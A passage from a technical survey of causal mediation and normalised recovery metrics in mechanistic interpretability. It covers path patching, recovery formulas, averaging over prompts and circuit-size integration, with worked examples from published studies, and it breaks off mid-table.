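Two paths can also cancel each other, as in the toy model of erasure, where one carries $x$ to the output and the other carries $-x$. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues count such a pair as unimportant because corrupting both together changes almost nothing. They restrict this conclusion to the prompts they tested, since the paths might not cancel on other inputs.

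### The recanting witness

Outside neural networks, researchers often can't measure a path-specific effect. Avin and colleagues illustrate this with AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS patients. In their example, AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and all three affect survival. To study how AZT and antibiotics interact, a researcher might ask how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without AZT.

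Pneumonia causes a problem because it must take two values at once. For its own effect on survival, it must have the value it would have under AZT, but for its effect on antibiotics, it must have the value it would have without AZT. Such a variable is called a "recanting witness", like a witness who says one thing and then takes it back. In general, Avin and colleagues show that experiments can't determine the effect if the cause reaches some variable along an open path, and that variable leads to the outcome along both an open path and a blocked one. AZT also causes headaches, for which patients take painkillers, but in this example headaches affect survival only through the painkillers. Researchers can therefore block the painkillers' effect on survival without the same problem.

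An invented example shows why experiments fail here. Suppose that the pneumonia rate is 50% with or without AZT, that everyone with pneumonia normally takes antibiotics, and that only patients with untreated pneumonia die. In population 1, AZT doesn't affect who gets pneumonia. In population 2, AZT causes pneumonia in half the patients and prevents it in the other half. Every trial gives the same results in both populations. But if patients take AZT with only the antibiotics they would have taken without AZT, everyone survives in population 1 and half the patients die in population 2.

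*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops a theory of mediation that avoids cross-world outcomes, so that future randomised trials could test its claims. Its results remain closely tied to the older theory's, except when there is a recanting witness.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues point out that the residual stream in a transformer is a recanting witness for every component. An experimenter can still measure effects along chosen paths, as with other cross-world outcomes, by saving the stream from both prompts and using each version on the paths that require it.

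But the experimenter still has to choose the values on the other paths, and this choice changes the measured effect. In the two-layer example, the path through $f_0$ into $f_1$ has an effect of 8 if the straight path is clean and 4 if it is corrupted. The same kind of difference arises between noising and denoising a component.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues argue that all corrupted paths should share one corrupted prompt. If three components compute the same thing and a fourth averages their outputs, a shared prompt produces a value that could occur in ordinary use, whereas three different prompts produce a mixture that the fourth component may never have received.

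As in other patching experiments, the replacement value affects which components seem to matter. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-", which the model continued with a number 88.1% of the time. When they corrupted the inputs of heads L5H6 and L6H1 with noise, one head at a time, the rate fell to 82.5% and 83.9%. When they instead used activations from a prompt with a different number, it stayed at 88.0% and 88.3%. They suggest that these heads help the model detect that a number has appeared, whatever its value.

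### Random draws instead of cross-world values

Statisticians often avoid the recanting witness by estimating a different quantity. *Heterogeneous Indirect Effects for Multiple Mediators using Interventional Effect Models* (Loh, Moerkerke and colleagues, 2019) uses interventional effects, which don't require the value that a mediator would have taken in the same person under another treatment. Interventional effects instead give the mediator a random value from its distribution among similar people under that treatment. Researchers can estimate such distributions from randomised trials, even without knowing how the mediators affect one another.

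With $\tilde M(a)$ for a random draw under treatment and $\tilde M(a')$ for one without it, the indirect effects through two mediators are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{IE}_1 &= E\big[Y(a', \tilde M_1(a), \tilde M_2(a'))\big] - E\big[Y(a', \tilde M_1(a'), \tilde M_2(a'))\big] \\
\mathrm{IE}_2 &= E\big[Y(a', \tilde M_1(a), \tilde M_2(a))\big] - E\big[Y(a', \tilde M_1(a), \tilde M_2(a'))\big]
\end{aligned}
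$$

The draws for different mediators are independent. In the AZT example, half the patients would then have pneumonia and a random half would take antibiotics, so the calculation has a quarter dying in both populations. This is wrong for both, because no patients in population 1 would die and half of those in population 2 would. The effects also still depend on how the mediators are numbered, since $\mathrm{IE}_1$ leaves the second mediator untreated while $\mathrm{IE}_2$ has the first one treated. Loh and colleagues recommend renumbering the mediators and checking how much the effects change. A separate term covers the effect transmitted through the mediators' dependence on each other.

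Researchers can compute an effect in a network without random draws. Random draws can still be useful when a researcher cares more about typical values than about one matched pair of prompts, and resample ablation with randomly chosen prompts already measures something close to an interventional effect.

Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, used interventional effects both to train a network and to evaluate it. They added a small network on top of a frozen model, with one vector for each human concept, such as "climb" and "dive" for an aircraft controller. The output depends only on these vectors, so the direct effect is zero. The total effect is therefore the sum of the effects through the concepts, plus a remainder for their interaction. Part of the training penalises any difference between the concepts' joint contribution and the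 sum of their separate contributions.

This approach uses training to remove interactions between concepts. If the training succeeds, credit for a concept no longer depends on the order in which a researcher switches the concepts on. But as Rountree and colleagues acknowledge, the measured effects are those of the added network. These effects don't show whether the frozen model combines the same concepts additively.

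## Normalised recovery: definition, variants and meaning

All the effects so far are in the units of the outcome, usually logits. An effect of 2 logits is large if changing the whole prompt moves the outcome by 4 logits, and small if it moves the outcome by 40. Researchers therefore often convert a patched outcome to a scale on which the corrupted run scores 0 and the clean run scores 1.

### A share of the total effect

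For a patched run with outcome $Y_p$, the normalised recovery is

$$R = \frac{Y_p - Y(a')}{Y(a) - Y(a')}$$

The denominator is the total effect of the prompt. Under denoising, $Y_p$ is $Y(a', M(a))$, so the numerator is the pure indirect effect and

$$R = \frac{\mathrm{PIE}}{\mathrm{TE}}$$

In the invented example, with outcomes of 3 (clean), −1 (corrupted), 2.6 (noised) and 1 (denoised), the recovery is $2/4$, or 50%.

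With noising, researchers usually want to know how much of the effect the patch removes, so they measure from the clean run:

$$\frac{Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))}{Y(a) - Y(a')} = \frac{\mathrm{TIE}}{\mathrm{TE}} = \frac{0.4}{4} = 10\%$$

Putting the noised outcome into the recovery formula instead gives $(2.6 + 1)/4 = 90\%$. This is PDE/TE, the share of the total effect that remains without the component. The same head can therefore score 50%, 10% or 90%, depending on the experiment and on which run is assigned a score of 1. The gap between 10% and 50% is the interaction as a share of the total effect, $-1.6/4 = -40\%$.

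Epidemiologists call an indirect effect divided by the total effect the "proportion mediated". This term is ambiguous because "natural indirect effect" is ambiguous. The proportion here is 50% by Pearl's definition and 10% by VanderWeele's convention.

### What the division achieves

Recovery doesn't depend on the scale or offset of the outcome. If every outcome changes from $Y$ to $cY + d$, the offset $d$ cancels in each difference and the factor $c$ cancels in the ratio. GPT-2 small's fixed preference for "John" over "Mary" is such an offset, so it cancels if it is the same in all the runs.

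Recovery also makes different tasks and models easier to compare. Zhang and Nanda report an average clean logit difference of 7.36 for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on factual prompts, and 0.5 for a four-layer model that completes the documentation of Python functions. A patch that changes the logit difference by 0.5 has an effect as large as the whole clean difference in the small model, but only 7% of the clean difference in GPT-J.

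A normalised score still depends on the choice of outcome, because the conversion from logits to probabilities is not linear. It also depends on the choice of corruption. GPT-2 small's logit difference on IOI falls from about 3.5 to about −3.5 when the two names swap roles, but only to about zero when three unrelated names replace them. A patch that adds 1 to the logit difference would score about 14% in the first case and 29% in the second.

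### Scores below 0, scores above 1, and sums

Recovery is a ratio of differences, so it can be below 0 or above 1. The IOI measurements by Vaidvanathan and colleagues, which used three unrelated names, show most of the possibilities. The table shows their average effects divided by the average total effect of 3.68 logits.

| Patched heads | Denoising, PIE/TE | Noising, TIE/TE |
|---|---|---|
| L9H9 (name mover) | 70% | 8% |
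| L9H6 (name mover) | 29% | −13% |
| L8H6 (S-inhibition) | −1% | 33% |
| L10H7 (negative name mover) | −44% | −34% |
| Sum over the 26 circuit heads | 95% | 154% |
| All 26 heads in one experiment | (not measured) | 129% |

A negative score under denoising, such as L10H7's, means the clean activation pushed the outcome further from the clean run. Under noising, a negative score means the model did better with the corrupted activation. This can happen even when a head helps, as with L9H6, if the rest of the model overcompensates.

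A score above 100% under noising, such as the 129% for all 26 circuit heads, means the patched run favours the answer less than the corrupted run does. Under denoising, it means the patched run favours the answer more than the clean run does. This typically happens when an experimenter restores components that help but not those that oppose them.

The same omission can also produce a score of exactly 100%. Suppose two components each add 3 logits to the answer, a third subtracts 3, and the corrupted run scores 0. The clean run then scores 3, and restoring just one helpful component recovers all of it. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a circuit with half the helpful components and none of the harmful ones can therefore look complete, and describe the problem as unsolved.

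Recoveries measured separately for each component add up to 100% only in special cases, such as when the components' effects are additive, don't overlap and together account for the total effect. Under denoising, the two inputs of an OR gate score 100% each, or 200% in total, while the two inputs of an AND gate score 0% each. The 95% in the table therefore doesn't show that each of the 26 heads does a separate part of the task.

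The same problem occurs with layers. Zhang and Nanda restored several neighbouring MLP layers of GPT-2 XL at once and compared the result with the sum of the layers' separate effects. With windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the highest joint effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the highest sum. Meng and colleagues used such windows to find that facts pass through the middle MLP layers, so their finding describes the joint effect of groups of layers. When Zhang and Nanda restored one layer at a time, the peak in the effect was weak.

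### The standard formula for positions and circuits

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, call the standard formula "percent recovery". They showed Gemma 3 27B a trivia question with the answer it had given earlier and asked it to rate its confidence by choosing one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". For the corrupted run, they replaced the embeddings of the answer's tokens with averages. They then restored the clean residual stream at one position and one layer. With ten possible ratings, there is no single wrong answer to subtract, so they used

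$$Y = z_{y^*} - \frac{1}{9} \sum_{k \neq y^*} z_k$$

where $z_{y^*}$ is the logit of the phrase that the model chose in the clean run and the $z_k$ are the logits of the other nine.

Restoring the line break just after the answer recovered part of this difference, peaking at layer 25, while restoring the next token recovered almost nothing. Restoring the last token of the prompt recovered nearly all of the difference in the late layers. Kumaran and colleagues expected this because the model computes its prediction from that position.

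They also recorded how often the first token of the rating changed, and for this outcome they "invert" the formula to

$$R = \frac{\mathrm{Rate}_{\text{corrupt}} - \mathrm{Rate}_{\text{patched}}}{\mathrm{Rate}_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

This is the standard formula with a clean rate of zero, because the clean run never differs from itself. The signs in the numerator and denominator cancel, so the formula needs no adjustment when lower outcomes are better.

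Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, apply the formula to whole circuits, in both directions. Let $Y_C$ be the outcome when the connections in a set $C$ have clean activations and all others have corrupted ones, and let $Y_{\bar C}$ be the outcome when this is reversed. Their two scores are then

$$F = \frac{Y_C - Y(a')}{Y(a) - Y(a')}, \qquad N = \frac{Y(a) - Y_{\bar C}}{Y(a) - Y(a')}$$

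$F$ is therefore PIE/TE with the whole circuit as the mediator, and $N$ is TIE/TE. $F$ also equals one minus the damage from noising everything outside the circuit. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu call a circuit faithful if $F$ is at least 85%, and they don't cap $F$ at 100%.

One study examined how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refuses harmful requests and flatters users, using directions in the residual stream that earlier work had linked to these behaviours. Some circuits produce the activation along such a direction, and others carry the effect of an artificial change in that activation to the output.

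| Circuit | $F$ | $N$ | $N - F$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produces the refusal direction, 699 connections | 98.8% | 93.9% | −5 points |
| Carries a change in the refusal direction, 8,000 connections | 87.1% | 99.7% | +13 points |
| Produces a sycophancy direction, 3,403 connections | 82.0% | 59.5% | −23 points |

The last column is the interaction between the circuit and the rest of the model, as a share of the total effect. The sycophancy circuit comes close to the 85% threshold, but ablating it leaves about 40% of the effect in place. Other connections can therefore produce much of the effect without the circuit, which $F$ alone does not show.

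### Formulas that change the baseline or the sign

A simpler score leaves out the corrupted run and divides the circuit's outcome by the full model's. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, use one minus such a ratio, which they call the fractional logit difference decrease:

$$\mathrm{FLDD} = \frac{Y(a) - Y_p}{Y(a)} = 1 - \frac{Y_p}{Y(a)}$$

If $Y_p$ is a noised outcome, this is TIE divided by the clean outcome instead of the total effect. A score of 100% means the logit difference has fallen to zero, so the model favours neither name.

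Their experiment shows why a study might need this version. They looked for the signal in GPT-2 small that encodes whether the repeated name came first or second. They patched between "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and the same prompt with the first two names swapped. The right answer is "Mary" in both prompts, so the total effect, which is the denominator in the standard formula, is close to zero. But patching the position signal alone can still make the model answer "John".

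| What they patched | FLDD | Model predicts the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole of MLP layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in MLP layer 8 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in that stream, found by training | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Another direction, from the name movers' gradients | 111.5% | 45.1% |

A negative score here means that the patch helped the model on average. Makelov and colleagues interpret a score above 100% to mean that the patch makes the model prefer the wrong name more often than not. Their last result casts doubt on this, since the average score is above 100% but the model predicted the wrong name in fewer than half of the cases. A minority of large changes could have raised the average, or the model could sometimes have predicted a token other than the two names.

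Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, changed the denominator in another way. Mamba is a recurrent architecture without attention heads. The version they studied was right on about 96% of IOI prompts, which in their case had three names. On some prompts the clean run may score below the corrupted one, which makes the usual denominator negative. A search for a high recovery would then favour components that make the wrong answer more likely. To prevent this, they took the absolute value:

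$$R_{\text{abs}} = \frac{Y_p - Y(a')}{|Y(a) - Y(a')|}$$

A score of 1 is said to mean that the model behaves as in the clean run, but this is no longer true for the prompts that motivated taking the absolute value of the denominator, where the clean outcome is lower than the corrupted one. If the clean outcome is −1 and the corrupted outcome is 1, a patch that reproduces the clean run exactly scores $(-1 - 1)/2 = -1$. If 4% of prompts were like this, the clean model would score 0.92 on average. The absolute value is useful for finding the parts of a model that do the task well, but keeping the sign is better for explaining what the model does, including its mistakes.

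The direction of the scale varies too. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso plot one minus their score, so that 1 means corrupted behaviour. *A Implies B* (2024) studies how Gemma and Mistral models solve small logic problems. It inserts activations from a prompt with a different question and reports a "calibrated" logit difference as the indirect effect. A value near 1 there means the component has a strong effect, whereas in a recovery score from noising it would mean the component has little effect.

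### Moving the zero point

The loss that remains after a patch, as a share of the whole scale, is

$$1 - R = \frac{Y(a) - Y_p}{Y(a) - Y_0}$$

where $Y_0$ is the outcome that scores 0. For a given clean outcome and a patched outcome below it, a lower zero point always gives a higher score.

In Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu's refusal experiment, several baselines could serve as the zero point for recovery. The log-odds of refusing averaged 4.943 in the intact model and −9.734 after they ablated 3,000 connections. They then restored one number per token, the activation along the refusal direction at layer 15, which brought the log-odds back to 4.099. They report a recovery of 94.2%. The table shows the recovery for the same 4.099 using other baselines from their paper, and using a baseline of zero.

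| What scores 0 | Log-odds | Score of 4.099 |
|---|---|---|
| Even odds, with no corrupted run | 0 | 82.9% |
| Refusal direction removed at layer 15 only | −4.064 | 90.6% |
| 3,000 connections ablated | −9.734 | 94.2% |
| Refusal direction removed at every layer | −12.642 | 95.2% |

The model falls 0.844 short of its normal log-odds in every row, but the unexplained share ranges from 17% to under 5%. The reported baseline is the right one for measuring how much of the damage the restoration repaired. But a threshold such as 85% means little unless the baseline is also given, because the same result fails it in the first row and passes it in the others.

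A patch that only destroys information can also score well above 0% if the corrupted run's logit difference is far below zero. When the corruption swaps the two names, the logit difference starts at about −3.5. A patch that destroys all information about the names would bring it to about zero, halfway to the clean value, and so score about 50%. Under the three-name corruption, where the logit difference starts near zero, the same damage would score close to 0%. Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to look at the two logits separately is therefore especially important for recoveries of around 50% when the corruption swaps the names.

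### Four outcomes for the same runs

To see how much the outcome matters, suppose "Mary" and "John" are the only possible next tokens in the invented example. Each run's logit difference then determines the probabilities of both tokens. The KL divergence measures how far a run's output distribution is from the clean run's, so it is zero for the clean run.

| Outcome | Clean | Corrupted | Denoised | Noised | Recovery by denoising | Loss by noising |
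|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 3 | −1 | 1 | 2.6 | 50% | 10% |
| Probability of "Mary" | 0.953 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.931 | 68% | 3% |
| Log probability of "Mary" | −0.049 | −1.313 | −0.313 | −0.072 | 79% | 2% |
| KL divergence from the clean run | 0 | 1.075 | 0.170 | 0.004 | 84% | 0.4% |

Every row uses the same runs and the same normalisation. Near the clean run, the model is confident, so the last 2 logits of the logit difference hardly change the probabilities. All the other outcomes therefore make denoising look more successful, and noising less harmful, than the logit difference does.

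Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most because components contribute additively to logits but not to probabilities. In their illustration, a component that raises one logit by 2 can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on what the rest of the model does. Log probability levels off once the right answer is the top prediction, and it can't distinguish a component that boosts "Mary" from one that boosts every name. Accuracy and rank change only when logits cross a threshold. For example, when Makelov and colleagues intervened on a direction in MLP layer 8, the logit difference fell by 46.7% but few predictions changed, although three such contributions together could have changed most of them.

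KL divergence penalises any departure from the clean distribution, so a circuit can't score better by leaving out the components that work against the answer, and recovery measured in KL divergence can't exceed 100%. But it also penalises changes unrelated to the task.

Probability is a particularly poor metric for detecting harmful components, because it can't fall below zero. In Zhang and Nanda's IOI experiments, the probability of the right answer was 0.48 in the clean run and 0.03 after the name swap. Even a patch that reduced this probability to zero would have a recovery of only $-0.03/0.45$, or about −7%. If the corrupted prompt uses three unrelated names instead of swapped ones, the lowest possible recovery is −0.1%.

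They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average over all heads. Under the name swap, a harmful head therefore had to lower the probability by 0.027, when it could fall by only 0.03. The negative name mover L11H10 lowered it by 0.022, so they missed this head using probability but found it using the logit difference. With three unrelated names, they missed both negative name movers using probability and again found them using the logit difference.

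### How far the choices change the findings

Zhang and Nanda also tested whether these choices affect Meng and colleagues' claim that GPT-2 XL retrieves facts at the last token of the subject. They assembled 145 pairs of factual prompts with equal lengths and different answers. They corrupted the subject, either by replacing it with the other prompt's subject or by adding noise to its embeddings. Then they restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, at each position. For each combination of corruption and outcome, they divided the summed effects at the subject's last token by those at its middle tokens:

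| Corruption | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Another subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When the subject is replaced and the effect is measured by probability, the last token matters over four times as much as the middle tokens. With the logit difference, the two matter nearly equally, and under noise the middle tokens matter more. Dividing by the total effect would not reconcile these results, because it divides both sums by the same number. The last token matters on every measure, but the evidence that it dominates depends heavily on measuring probability.

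The choice of corruption method had a large effect of its own. The peak in the middle MLP layers was two to five times as high under noise as with a replaced subject. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, however, replacement gave the sharper peak, by a factor of up to four, so no fixed correction converts results from one method to the other.

On IOI, restoring the values of the S-inhibition heads gave a recovery of 1.04 after a name swap but only 0.49 after noise. This fits the earlier evidence that noise disrupts the name movers. Noise also made L0H10, a duplicate-token head that helps with the task, appear harmful when Zhang and Nanda measured probability or KL divergence.

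Some findings were the same for every combination of corruption and outcome. For example, in the four-layer model that completes Python documentation, heads L3H0 and L3H6 stood out with both corruptions and all three outcomes. An earlier study had identified them as the heads that copy the answer. The choice of corruption and outcome matters most for components with moderate, indirect or negative effects.

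In 2026, Vaidvanathan and colleagues independently found that the choice of corrupted prompt determines which IOI heads rank as important, which supports the earlier result about corruption. Support for the logit difference comes mostly from its adoption. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso cite Zhang and Nanda's recommendation, and Kumaran and colleagues give the same argument from linearity, but neither study repeats the comparison. Heimersheim and Nanda's guide and the study by Makelov and colleagues share an author with the original paper, so they are not independent confirmation. However, Kumaran and colleagues reported three outcomes side by side in a model more than four times the size of GPT-J, and the same two positions stood out on all three. This suggests that a strong effect will usually show up whichever outcome is measured, but it doesn't test the weaker and negative effects on which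 Zhang and Nanda's metrics disagreed.

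## Averaging recovery over prompts, and small denominators

Studies usually report one recovery score for a whole set of prompts. How they average matters because recovery divides by the total effect, which varies from prompt to prompt. A change of 0.1 logits in the patched outcome moves recovery by 2.5 percentage points when the clean and corrupted outcomes are 4 logits apart, but by 100 points when they are 0.1 logits apart.

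### Mean of ratios and ratio of sums

Suppose a researcher denoises one component on three prompts (the numbers are invented):

| Prompt | TE | PIE | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 500% |

The mean of the three recoveries is 200%, although the component restores half of the effect on the two prompts where there is much to restore. Dividing the summed PIE of 4.5 by the summed TE of 8.1 gives 56%. In symbols, with $n$ running over $N$ prompts, the two averages are

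$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \frac{\mathrm{PIE}_n}{\mathrm{TE}_n}, \qquad R_{\text{sum}} = \frac{\sum_n \mathrm{PIE}_n}{\sum_n \mathrm{TE}_n} = \sum_n w_n \frac{\mathrm{PIE}_n}{\mathrm{TE}_n}, \quad w_n = \frac{\mathrm{TE}_n}{\sum_k \mathrm{TE}_k}$$

The ratio of sums is therefore also an average of recoveries, but it weights each prompt by its total effect. Prompt 3 has a weight of about 1% instead of a third. Dividing the mean PIE by the mean TE gives the same result as the ratio of sums.

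The mean of ratios measures the share of the effect that a component restores on an average prompt, while the ratio of sums measures the share it restores of the effect summed over the whole set. The ratio of sums is steadier but can also mislead. Suppose nine prompts out of ten have a total effect of 0.5 each, of which the component restores nothing, and the tenth has a total effect of 10, which it restores fully. The ratio of sums is 69%, but the mean of ratios is 10%, which better describes what happens on most prompts.

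Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, compare the two averages for whole circuits. They measure unfaithfulness, the distance between a circuit's recovery and 1, and call the two versions the outer and the inner expectation:

$$U_{\text{outer}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n |1 - R_n|, \qquad U_{\text{inner}} = |1 - R_{\text{sum}}|$$

Here $R_n$ is the circuit's recovery on prompt $n$. If a circuit produced the results above on the three prompts, its outer unfaithfulness would be 1.67 and its inner unfaithfulness 0.44.

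They recommend the inner version for two reasons. First, search methods normally pick connections by their average effect over all prompts, so the circuit is designed to account for the summed behaviour, which the inner version measures. They concede that a search could instead divide each prompt's contribution by that prompt's total effect, which would suit the outer version. Second, extreme scores on prompts with small total effects give little information about the circuit.

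### Where the extreme scores come from

The evidence for that second reason comes mainly from GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. In one experiment, Wu and colleagues gave GPT-2 small a plural noun followed by "from the" and another plural noun. The outcome was the probability of plural verbs minus that of singular verbs, and the corrupted prompt made the first noun singular. They searched for a separate circuit of about 826 connections for each prompt, so averaging connection scores over different prompts could not have caused high unfaithfulness. Most prompts still had low unfaithfulness, but one reached about 20, meaning the circuit's outcome differed from the full model's by about 20 times the total effect.

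Adding connections to a circuit did not reliably reduce its unfaithfulness. On the same prompt, a circuit of 31 connections had an unfaithfulness of 0.267, while a larger circuit had an unfaithfulness of about 80. A small circuit can match the model on a single prompt by coincidence, so Wu and colleagues also report a "pessimistic" score, the worst value among circuits of at least the given size.

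This pessimistic score was highest on prompts with small total effects. Without dividing by the total effect, the gap between the circuit's outcome and the model's tended to be larger on prompts with larger total effects. The extreme scores therefore come largely from the denominator. The pattern was broadly the same in other templates and tasks, though many of the correlations were not significant. For Greater-Than, it held only when the prompts with the largest total effects were excluded, because the gap shrank again on those prompts.

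They also found that most of the difference between prompts with large and small total effects comes from the few most important connections, while the contributions of minor ones change only a little. On a prompt with a small effect, the contributions are spread more evenly, so a circuit of fixed size captures a smaller share of them.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the variation between prompts is "largely benign". That seems right for a score of 20, but less so for moderate shortfalls. If a circuit captures a smaller share of the effect on prompts where the effect is small, it explains less of the model's behaviour on those prompts. The ratio of sums gives the most weight to the prompts where circuits do best, so its results will tend to be stable but too favourable.

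### Errors that cancel

Opposite errors on different prompts cancel in both the mean of ratios and the ratio of sums. If two prompts each have a total effect of 4, and a circuit restores 6 on one and 2 on the other, the recoveries are 150% and 50%. Both averages are 100%, and the inner unfaithfulness is zero. The outer unfaithfulness is 0.5, because it takes the absolute value before averaging. The argument about small denominators leaves out this advantage of the outer version.

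Wu and colleagues report that Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found, in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), that a circuit can be faithful over a set of prompts while its scores on individual prompts vary widely.

Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, use the mean of ratios as a stopping rule in their search for the circuits that four models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters use to detect mistakes in simple arithmetic. On each prompt, they divide the circuit's logit difference between answers such as "invalid" and "valid" by the full model's, and they average these ratios. The formula does not subtract the outcome of a corrupted run, so the denominator is small whenever the full model gives the two answers similar logits, regardless of its output on the corrupted prompt.

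Starting with the 100 highest-scoring connections, they added 20 at a time until the average was between 99% and 101%. The resulting circuits had 100 to 900 connections, less than 0.1% of the total. Any circuit whose excesses and shortfalls balance across prompts meets this rule. The process can also stop where the average is only passing through 100% on its way up or down, and we can't detect that from the average alone.

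### Dropping prompts and taking absolute values

The simplest fix is to drop prompts with a small denominator. In the three-prompt example, a cutoff of 0.2 removes prompt 3 and lowers the mean of ratios from 200% to 50%, but a cutoff of 0.05 leaves it at 200%. Because the score can depend this much on the cutoff, a paper should report both.

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use a very low one. They corrupted one step in a model's written reasoning and measured the loss of confidence in the answer:

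$$\mathrm{NLDD} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupt}}}{|\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}}|} \times 100$$

where LD is the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit among the wrong ones, rescaled for comparison between models. They drop cases in which the clean value is within $10^{-6}$ of zero. This prevents division by zero but hardly prevents instability, since a case with a clean value of 0.001 stays in, and a loss of 0.5 then scores 50,000%. The absolute value doesn't help either, because it only fixes the sign of the denominator, as in Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's score for Mamba.

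Many studies also keep only the prompts that the model answers correctly, as Ye and colleagues do. This removes some small or negative denominators, but the result then describes only the prompts that remain. Bertolazzi and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model judged both prompts correctly. Qwen2.5-1.5B did so on about 60% of pairs, so its circuit describes how the model detects errors when it succeeds.

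### Clipping the score

Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, searched for the circuit behind a model's answer to a single question, often a multiple-choice question from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. They therefore needed a score that works on one prompt, without averaging. Their corrupted prompt kept the answer options but replaced the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" Sometimes the model favoured the right option more strongly without the question than with it, which made the total effect negative.

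Plain recovery fluctuated widely as the circuits grew, even after they averaged it over 152 astronomy questions. On IOI, it mostly stayed between 0 and 1. They therefore clip the score, which they call Normalised Deviation Faithfulness (NDF):

$$\mathrm{NDF} = 1 - \min\big(|1 - R|,\, 1\big)$$

A circuit that matches the model's outcome exactly scores 1, and one that misses it by at least the total effect, in either direction, scores 0. The table gives their three examples from Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. The outcome is the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the other three, and the last column is the circuit's outcome minus the model's.

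| Question | Clean | Corrupted | Circuit | Recovery | NDF | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 | +0.14 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 | −0.08 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 | −1.09 |

Question 2 has a negative total effect, so its recovery of 1.32 looks like an excess even though the circuit favours the right answer less than the model does. NDF handles this sensibly, but it gives questions 1 and 3 the same score of zero, even though the circuit is close to the model on question 1 and fails completely on question 3. Clipping stops a small denominator from producing a huge number, but the prompt still gets a bad score for a small error. In the invented three-prompt example, the mean NDF is 33%, below both the 50% on the first two prompts and the 56% from the ratio of sums.

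Clipping also gives even useless circuits a positive average score. An unclipped score can fall below zero on some prompts and offset chance matches on others, but NDF can't. Wu and Barez found that random circuits score 0.1 to 0.2 on MMLU and on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. Their main result, a score of about 0.6 for circuits with 1.3% of the model's connections, should be compared with that range instead of with zero.

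They obtained the 0.6 by building ten circuits for each question, one from the question itself and nine from paraphrases, and keeping the one with the highest NDF on the original question. Picking the best of ten raises any noisy score. This selection can't explain the whole result, however, because on the astronomy questions the best of ten random circuits stayed near 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 connections, ten times as many.

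Wu and Barez tested whether NDF measures something useful by switching off gender-related features in the best and worst of ten circuits, using 32 prompts on which GPT-2 small made strongly gendered predictions. Switching off features from the best circuits reduced the bias by 0.81 logits on average, compared with 0.23 for the worst. This supports NDF as a measure of circuit quality, but it doesn't test clipping, because they chose prompts with a large difference in probability between "he" and "she". Denominators are probably large on these prompts, so plain recovery might have ranked the circuits in much the same way.

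### Integrating over circuit sizes

A circuit's recovery also depends on how many connections the researcher keeps. *MIB* (2025), the paper that introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, avoids picking one size by integrating over all of them. If $f(k)$ is the recovery of the circuit that keeps a proportion $k$ of the connections, its two scores are

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

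The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher, and therefore better, for methods that find components which help with the task. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is best at 0, and is lower for methods whose circuits behave more like the model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends CPR for finding what makes a model perform well, and CMD for explaining its whole algorithm, including unwanted behaviour.

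CPR and CMD can rank methods differently. Suppose one method's circuits recover 60%, 140%, 140% and 60% at four equally spaced sizes, and another's recover 90% at each. The first has the better CPR, 1.0 against 0.9, but the second has the better CMD, 0.1 against 0.4. In CPR, excesses at some sizes offset shortfalls at others, just as excesses on some prompts offset shortfalls on others in the average over prompts.

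*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* objects that CMD can penalise a method for correctly identifying components that work against the answer. These components have large effects, so the method includes them early, which lowers the recovery of its small circuits. The objection applies mainly to small circuits, since recovery must return to 100% once the circuit contains the whole model.

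Integration does nothing about small denominators, because the total effect is the same at every size. It can also hide the part of the curve that matters. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, trained two copies of GPT-2 small further, one normally and one to withstand small hostile changes to its token embeddings, and compared their IOI circuits:

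| Model | Area under the recovery curve | Connections for 70% | For 85% | For 90% | For 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
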